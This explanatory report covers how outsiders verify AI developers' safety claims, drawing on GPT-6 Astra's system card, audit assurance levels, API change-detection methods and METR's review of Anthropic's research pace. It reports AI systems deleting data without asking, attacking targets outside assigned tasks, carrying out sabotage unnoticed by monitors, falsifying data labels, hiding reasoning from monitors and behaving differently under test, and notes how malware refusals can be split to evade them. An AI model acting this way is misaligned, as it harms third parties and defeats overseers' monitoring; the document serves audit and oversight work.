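# Checking AI Developers' Safety and Compliance Claims Over Time

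## Safety and compliance claims, and what checking them involves

Companies that build large AI models publish safety claims about how dangerous those models are, how the company tested them and what safeguards surround them. They also make compliance claims, in which they state that they obey a law, meet a technical standard or keep to rules they have published for themselves. Customers and the public can rarely see the evidence behind either kind of claim, so outside testers, auditors and regulators have begun to examine it. Krywko (2026) reported in September that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

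### One claim and the questions behind it

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated that it was "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly, an aligned model stays within what its users and developers have authorised. The main number behind the claim comes from a simulation that OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report it published alongside the model. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had both models write that turn afresh, while another model imitated the software tools. An automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Level 3 covers acts such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user.

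Checking the claim requires knowing which versions were compared, because OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. It also requires knowing how the test worked. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour, and it is impossible to tell how much from the two counts alone.

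Checking a claim also involves finding out who ran the test and what the measurements omit. OpenAI ran this test with its own monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran others. In its simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI had also noticed its agents communicating with the same user's other agents inside Codex, and it states that none of its measurements of communication between agents capture this.

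Some outside testers routinely publish the answers to such questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, follows a voluntary standard for evaluators called AEF-1. It discloses which model configurations it could use, for how long, who paid, and whether anything it removed from the public report affects the conclusions.

### Four kinds of claim

The flag counts are a **test result**. A checker could refute them by repeating the test on the same versions and getting a different result, or by finding an error in the set-up. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier runs. "Better aligned" is a broader claim than any single test can support, and a checker could refute it with a different test even if the original flag counts were correct.

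A claim about a **safeguard in operation** concerns the running product. OpenAI says that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using activity in external deployment for misaligned behaviour. A single stretch of unmonitored tool use would disprove this, but only someone with the server records could find it. Whether the monitor works is a separate question, and a harmful act that it failed to flag would be evidence against it. In OpenAI's own stress tests, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, when told to, without alerting the company's internal monitors.

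**Adherence to the developer's own framework** means following the safety framework a developer has published, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's framework includes a "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI says in its post *Path to Astra* that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI says that once it judged that Astra might reach this level, it tightened its internal controls and paused any work that did not meet them. A dated record showing that non-compliant work continued would refute that claim. Checkers sometimes need no inside access. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that xAI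 committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

To refute a claim of **compliance with a law or standard**, a checker needs evidence of what the company did and an interpretation of what the rule requires. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a rule requires only a document, a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

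### From a test to a licence

Most of the vocabulary for checking such claims comes from older industries, and the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines it. The claim about Astra can illustrate each term in turn.

OpenAI's simulation is an *evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and it produces a number. If OpenAI states, based on that number, that Astra meets some requirement, the statement is a *declaration*, ISO/IEC's term for an attestation by the party that supplies the product. This is true even if OpenAI hires a consultant, because work done on the company's behalf and under its control counts as the company's own.

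If an independent group now obtains the tasks and both models, reruns a sample and reads the flagged cases, it is doing *verification*, which means using evidence beyond OpenAI's word to find out whether the claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists confirming safety claims among the uses of outside assessment. ISO/IEC use the term verification for statements about events and results that already exist. They use validation for statements about future use, and it confirms only that the statement is plausible. "We tested the model and found the risk low" contains both kinds of statement, and the part about risk is harder to check.

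An *audit* needs requirements written beforehand, and "better aligned" is not a requirement. An auditor could work with a rule such as "the company runs its alignment tests on the version it releases, and staff outside the product team review the results", collecting records, interviewing people and reporting how far the company met it. In *certification*, an independent body then issues a written statement that the company meets the rule. The body can later suspend or withdraw the statement, which carries no legal guarantee of its own. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. That body's authority may come from government or from market acceptance. *Licensing* is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A licence could cover the auditor or the release of Astra, though no single body currently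 licenses AI auditors.

### How much assurance, and over what period

Financial auditors distinguish two strengths of conclusion, and the terms have spread to other kinds of audit. For *reasonable assurance* the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the claim is correct in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence that still stops short of certainty. For *limited assurance* the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. Applied to OpenAI's monitoring, limited assurance might rest on interviews and a reading of the monitoring policy. Reasonable assurance would mean tracing a sample of real traffic through to the monitor's records, and probably planting some harmful actions to see whether the monitor caught them. (One proposal for AI audits, the AI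 Assurance Levels, has four grades.)

The period a check covers also limits what it can establish. A check on 3 September can establish that a monitor was running that day, but sampling several months of records can reveal a week when someone switched it off. Test results apply to one version of a system at one time, but claims about safeguards and about following a framework nearly always cover a period, so a single visit cannot support them.

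### When to check

| Moment | What a check can establish | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still hold the model back | Late changes to the model or its safeguards |
| At release | Whether the shipped product matches the published claim | Failures that appear only with many users or long use |
| At fixed intervals | Whether safeguards still run and old results still hold | Whatever happens between two dates |
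| After a material change | Whether the earlier conclusion covers the new system | Changes that nobody reports |
| After an incident | Why the earlier claim failed | Near misses that never came to light |

A check done too early examines something other than the finished product. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra. Early checks also tend to be rushed, because they fall in the last days before a launch. SecureBio had agreed on five business days with Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Passing an early check can also do harm if buyers keep relying on the result after the system has changed.

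Delay does more harm when the claim is false, because users bear the risk in the meantime. The mistaken HealthBench figures stood for 19 days, probably with little consequence. A mistaken claim about a model's hacking ability could do serious damage in that time, and if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot take them back.

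Seven of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule, although fixed intervals are simple to promise. Naver, a South Korean company, sets its tests for every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Deciding what counts as a material change is harder than setting a fixed interval. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The underlying model is the same, but an agent that never stops can go wrong in ways that a test of single coding turns would miss. Developers can also use incidents to improve their tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test with a planted target to see whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task.

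### Models that recognise a test

Test results are evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. It may also behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues took 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice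 unprompted. They did not measure whether a model acts on what it notices.

That gap limited what Apollo could conclude about Astra in its three days of testing. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Given that and the short testing window, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, which falls short even of limited assurance.

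However, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol after OpenAI removed from its Codex simulation every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. Both results depend on awareness that the model writes down, which Li and colleagues regard as a lower bound on actual awareness. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI's filter would not remove such cases.

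### What developers have promised about outside checks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100%. Firm commitments earned more than discretionary ones. One researcher scored three of the four areas and a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Overall results ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. On outside checks the best scores were these:

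| Promise in the framework | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Outside audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify that security measures suffice | Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse suffice | OpenAI 25%, G42 25% |
| No interference with outsiders' findings | 0% for all twelve |

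The top scores need some discounting. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company. Anthropic's 75% is for a roughly yearly review that checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they reduced the risk. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they graded. The grades measure written promises, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly.

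Even so, the wording of a commitment determines what anyone can check later. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, under its framework, xAI only "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, so nothing it does could break that promise. The zeros in the last row cover only the developers' side. The protection that does exist comes from the evaluator, SecureBio, whose terms bar developers from redacting results to hide unfavourable findings.

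## A proposal for audit levels and for findings that expire

An outside audit can take three days or three years, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how long it took. In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed grading every audit of a frontier AI developer at one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They count a developer as "frontier" if its general-purpose systems are at most about a year behind the best in existence. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want audit findings to expire, so that a conclusion counts only while the assumptions behind it still hold.

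### What each level adds

At AAL-1 the auditors work mainly through the model's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests and receives answers. They also get access that customers usually lack: several versions of the model, its chain of thought, the scores it gives to every possible next word (its logits), and a way to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The company also provides an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make a limited attempt to bypass the safeguards and interview key staff. They would notice a model that writes working exploit code in a standard test, or a safeguard that is easy to bypass. They would probably miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out. They would also miss an undisclosed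 training run, because at this level they accept most of what the company tells them.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can see some of the system's internals, remove every safeguard, and read samples of training logs, records of computing use and reports of past incidents. They also read the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and compare the release checklists with what staff tell them. This can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows. However, the auditors would miss a problem in an unsampled system or a sustained cover-up, because they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

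At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system or decision, including the model weights. Automated tools monitor the models, the releases and the use of computing hardware. A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so if the auditors can account for nearly all of the company's chip-hours, the company has little room to hide one. The auditors should catch most concealment, but a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring itself, by colluding with others, or by using chips compromised before delivery.

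AAL-4 is for people who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. One use would be to check that American and Chinese developers keep to an agreement between their governments. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing. They could still miss an evasion technique that nobody had thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

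| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

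The AAL authors call the cost figures very uncertain, and the last two dates assume that significant investment begins soon.

AAL-1 describes work that evaluators had already done. According to the proposal, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out one of the first such audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The date for AAL-2 now looks optimistic. It depended on standard methods, which Krywko reported were still missing in September 2026. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and no single body yet licenses them. The three- and four-day outside tests of GPT-6 Astra were shorter than even AAL-1 envisages. A test that short may answer a narrow question about one ability, but it leaves no time to compare a company's policies with its practice. For the upper levels, the proposal describes an early trial in which Anthropic and the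 UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations inside protected hardware, so that neither side saw the other's secrets. The trial covered only small models that were not in production.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can be correct about one model and still give readers a false impression of the company that built it. The AAL paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it.

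A developer runs many models at once, including public versions, early builds for partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and research models that only staff use. An auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved product, a problem called portfolio blindness. For example, the public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal coding agent with fewer safeguards has permission to change the company's servers.

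Configuration drift happens when the weights stay the same but the company changes something around them, such as a filter, the tools the model may use, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation). OpenAI's "dots" put Astra into a new setting of this kind.

Parts of a system that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. If a model refuses to write malware, an attacker could split the job into ten harmless-looking requests, send each in a separate conversation and assemble the answers. An auditor who tested single conversations would see ten acceptable replies. Testing a model in isolation can also overstate the risk, because strong controls around the model may prevent harm from abilities that look alarming on their own.

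The fourth form concerns security. A company may guard its public API well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. According to the AAL paper, at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

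### Three rhythms, and what ends a finding

How often an auditor should review something depends on how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so the AAL paper suggests reviewing them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review of whether the controls worked and whether the company's decision was sound. Settings, API behaviour and patterns of use can change within a day, so the paper proposes software that monitors them continuously and alerts the auditor when something leaves the range that the certificate covers. The lead auditor then has to combine the results. For example, a yearly review might find a sensible rule about filter changes, while the daily logs show that nobody follows it.

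Every certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also state what counts as a material change to those conditions. The company would be expected to warn the auditor of coming changes. After a material change, the certificate would carry a flag or drop to a lower status until someone had reviewed the change. In aviation, a company must similarly apply to amend its approval if its organisation or activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements. A simpler variant of the proposal gives each certificate an end date.

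The difficult part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have working thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters. According to the AAL proposal, there is no such consensus about what should trigger a new AI audit, such as how large a gain in capability would have to be. Naver's rule, which is to test again when performance rises sixfold, is easy to apply, but a developer could switch off a filter entirely without triggering it. A rule that caught every change would also fail, because companies may adjust settings so often that an auditor who reopened the case each time would never finish.

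### An example: one test, then two changes

Suppose an auditor spends three weeks in March testing one version of a model. The model has no tools. A filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. The auditor sends 1,000 requests for help with hacking, and 20 get past the filter. The auditor then switches the filter off, sends all 1,000 again and finds no working attack in the answers. The company's written policy requires two managers to approve any change to the filter. The auditor concludes that there is no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

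In May customers complain about blocked requests, and the company raises the cut-off to 0.8. In July it gives the model a tool that runs code and returns the result.

| Finding in March | After the looser filter (May) | After the new tool (July) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 requests pass the filter | Lapses. 20 is now only a minimum | No further effect, if the filter reads only the request |
| Without the filter, no answer contains a working attack | Stands | Lapses. The model can now test its code and try again |
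| No evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Stands, because it rests on the unfiltered test | Lapses |
| A policy requires two approvals for filter changes | True of the document. The May approval record will show whether managers followed it | No further effect |

An auditor who kept the March scores can correct the first finding without a new test. If 90 of the blocked requests scored between 0.5 and 0.8, then 110 now reach the model. The third finding remained valid past May only because the auditor had also tested the model without its filter. If the auditor had tested only the filtered system, nobody would know what the model does with those 90 requests, and the conclusion would have lapsed two months earlier. It is therefore useful to test the layers of a system separately as well as together, provided that the final conclusion is about the whole system.

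The July change is harder to address because a single failed attempt in March is weak evidence about a model that can run its code, read the error message and try fifty more times. The auditor would have to repeat the hacking tests with the tool switched on.

### Finding out whether the model is still the same

All of this assumes that the company reports its changes. An auditor can check by comparing the model's behaviour at two times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the auditor records a baseline from the original model, then later samples the API again and decides whether the parameters are still the same. The auditor can easily raise a false alarm or miss a real change, because a language model's output is partly random, and a different graphics chip or a misrouted request can alter it even when nobody has changed the model.

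The most recent method comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies. Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is), their own penalties for repetition and their own system prompts. Mei and colleagues reasoned that such settings shift all of a provider's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. Their test has five steps:

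1. The checker sends 200 different prompts to the API and collects one answer to each.
2. The checker feeds each answer into a trusted copy of the advertised model, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position the copy gives a probability to every possible token. From these the checker computes the surprisal s of the token that actually appeared, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The checker also computes the surprisal H to expect on average if the copy had written the text itself, and the variance σ² around that average.
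3. The checker combines these into one score per answer, z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ². If an answer's total surprisal is 60, the copy's expected total is 40 and the variances add up to 16, then z = 20/4 = 5. An answer typical of the model scores near 0.
4. The checker recomputes all the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, and keeps the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This cancels a shift that affects the whole batch.
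5. The checker counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the number of odd answers that 95% of those audits did not exceed. They used the largest of these numbers as the threshold. For Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary user settings, it was 5, so six odd answers out of 200 would raise an alarm.

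They tried the method on 26 API endpoints (separate access points, each run by a provider) that served one of two open-weight models. They had classed these endpoints as honest after reading the documentation and running a short probe. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. To simulate dishonest endpoints, they mixed real answers from substitute models into honest ones. With 10% of the answers replaced, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took up to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

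The test was worst at detecting answers from the previous release of the same model. With short answers, it caught a 10% substitution 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the provider. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, it almost never caught a 10% substitution, and it caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This matters for auditors because a developer that quietly updates its model replaces one release with a closely related one. The developer would also normally replace every answer, but Mei and colleagues tested nothing above 25%. A complete replacement provides more evidence, but step 4 could cancel part of it by removing any shift shared by the whole batch.

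The method also needs a copy of the audited version that returns complete logits, which is an obstacle when the model is closed. AAL-1 includes access to logits, so the developer could in principle keep such a copy available. With only the 20 most likely tokens, which many APIs expose, detection on the longer Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as a change. The test flagged a change in 79% to 99% of audits of a provider that openly added its own system prompt. Mei and colleagues set that provider apart from the ordinary honest ones, but a safety auditor might well want to know about a new system prompt.

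Earlier methods compared two sets of text directly. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin measured how similar answers are within the API's set, within a trusted copy's set, and between the two sets. If the similarity between the sets is clearly lower, different models probably wrote them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) added the case of a provider that deliberately cheats by sending anything that looks like a test to the genuine model, so the checker's prompts have to resemble ordinary traffic. Neither method detected a 10% substitution in short-answer trials by Mei and colleagues. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both methods and calibrated them to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which makes any test less sensitive.

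Substitution happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports on 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The researchers sent each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compared its answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check and three more deviated substantially. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers that resembled those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

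*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) has the largest record of changes over time. Its researchers requested a single token from 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities. They counted a change only when their measure of difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. They found 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. They had no complete list of real changes to check against, so the method's error rate in the field is unknown. On a benchmark with known answers, it scored 0.915 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while *Model Equality Testing* scored 0.670. It cost 14 cents a year to run, compared with $146 for *Model Equality Testing*. At that price, the continuous rhythm is plausible for APIs that return log probabilities.

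### Commitments and attestation

A company that cooperates can offer firmer evidence through a *cryptographic commitment*. The developer runs the file of model weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. The auditor keeps the string from March and recomputes it in July from the file on the company's server. If the strings match, the file is the same.

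A match does not show that the server uses this file to answer customers. Nor does it cover the filter, the tools or the system prompt unless the developer committed to those as well. A mismatch is hard to interpret because a trivial correction and a dangerous retraining both change the string completely. A *zero-knowledge proof* could address the first problem by letting the developer prove mathematically that the committed model had produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. According to the AAL paper, this is promising, but such proofs still need far too much computation for practical use at scale.

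With *hardware attestation*, the auditor gets evidence from the machine that runs the AI system. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with that key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of the audited system. If the software also verifies the weights before loading them, the auditor can tell which model is running on that machine.

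The evidence covers only the machines that take part, so a developer with 10,000 servers could attest 9,000 of them and run something else on the rest. This is why the highest assurance levels also require an account of all computing hardware. The auditor must also trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody tampered with the chip during delivery. Both techniques establish only that a system is unchanged, so if the March audit missed a dangerous ability, a perfect match in July means the system still has it.

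### When the developer chooses the time and depth

AI companies have described a looser arrangement. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". These outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report says that a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need.

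There is a practical case for letting the developer decide when its claims are checked. Few organisations can do the work, so it makes sense to send them where a test is likely to reveal something, and the developer knows its own systems best. But the developer also has commercial reasons to have the checks done late or briefly. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviews of a safety argument are "point-in-time assessments" and may miss later changes or decline. Its report has no rule for when an old result stops counting, and expiry would provide one.

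Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, take a narrower question. The lead author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In the reviews they describe, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, without judging whether the framework is any good. They offer companies three packages:

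| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How the company says it governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
| Published result | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not compliant | Nothing waits | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
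| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package resembles the Forum's position on timing. The yearly reviews would fit the slowest of the three schedules in the AAL proposal, and a year is a reasonable interval for checking committees and sign-off procedures. Homewood and colleagues list reviews triggered by events as an option but don't include them in any of the packages. With only annual reviews, a company could loosen a filter the week after a review, and almost a year could pass before a reviewer asked who had approved the change.

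### Objections to cost and feasibility

Expiry makes auditing more expensive. A company that made one material change a month and bought a new AAL-1 audit each time would pay $3.6 million a year at the lower estimate, which is within the range given for AAL-3. It could avoid most of this cost if the auditor repeated only the tests affected by each change, as in the March example. According to the AAL proposal, automation should lower costs further, but more dangerous systems may need more testing, which would cancel the saving.

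The fee is also only part of the cost. Homewood and colleagues note that managers, lawyers and engineers spend hours on a review, and that some of these costs stay the same however small the review is. They advise companies to choose a narrower scope, appoint one person to deal with the reviewers, and fix obvious problems in an internal review first. This advice helps large developers more than small ones, for which the fixed costs may still be too high. The AAL paper supports wide participation for a related reason. If only careful companies pay for audits, rivals that skip them gain an advantage.

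Developers also worry that audits will expose their secrets, because an auditor with deep access sees material that a thief or competitor would want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. To reduce the risk, Homewood and colleagues propose vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, dividing sensitive material between them and keeping the most valuable documents in a supervised room. Banks already admit outside reviewers on such terms. These precautions don't remove the risk entirely, and they slow the work down, which matters when the whole test lasts four days.

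At the upper levels, auditors have the harder task of proving that nothing is missing from what they have been shown. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor cannot inspect what nobody has disclosed. The AAL paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. It suggests starting with simple measures, such as rewards for whistleblowers and auditors who work inside the company, while researchers improve chip accounting and cryptography. Buyers and regulators cannot yet count on the higher levels, because this is a plan for finding out whether they can work.

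Employees may keep quiet in interviews. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and the money staff stand to make from a successful launch. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and legal protection for whistleblowers should help with the first two. The financial motive is harder to remove, although the researchers suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. Reviewers also have a financial motive if the company they examine pays them.

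Finally, some promises are too vague for anyone to audit, like xAI's "may" clause. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments that name a condition and the action that follows. For example, a company could commit to consulting an expert before release if a model reaches a certain test score. A reviewer could then check the date and record of the consultation.

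## Anthropic and METR: outside evaluators test a published claim

In September 2026 Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's research, a claim specific enough for outsiders to check. The nonprofit evaluator METR was already studying the same question with Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

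The pace matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. Outsiders find the pace hard to measure because most of the research happens inside a few companies.

### What METR could see

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress soon. Its staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to METR's own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. They thought a large speed-up would be surprising in principle, because each advance tends to be harder than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. Some other input would have to grow a great deal to make up for both.

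*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys, counts of code written, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

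This is far more than an evaluator can learn by sending questions to a model, but METR did not collect most of it independently. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time gathering data, analysing it and commenting on the work, so the findings depend partly on the company's good faith. AAL-2 auditors would gather most of the evidence themselves.

### A doubling with wide margins

The report's most precise estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the current pace, for well-specified tasks only, is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

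The result depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that with only the released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5.

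METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence of AI's role, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster worker does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the week's work still takes 54% of the old time. The researcher is then only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

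One METR researcher had tried to answer a related question using only public figures. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his model and conclusion. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no human besides Kwa had. Even if he was right about output per researcher, public figures on code could not show how fast the models were improving.

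METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI has at times underestimated how much a model's practical effects grew. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

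### How far the two sides disagree

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to say by exactly how much. He and METR also agree that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It mainly assists human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

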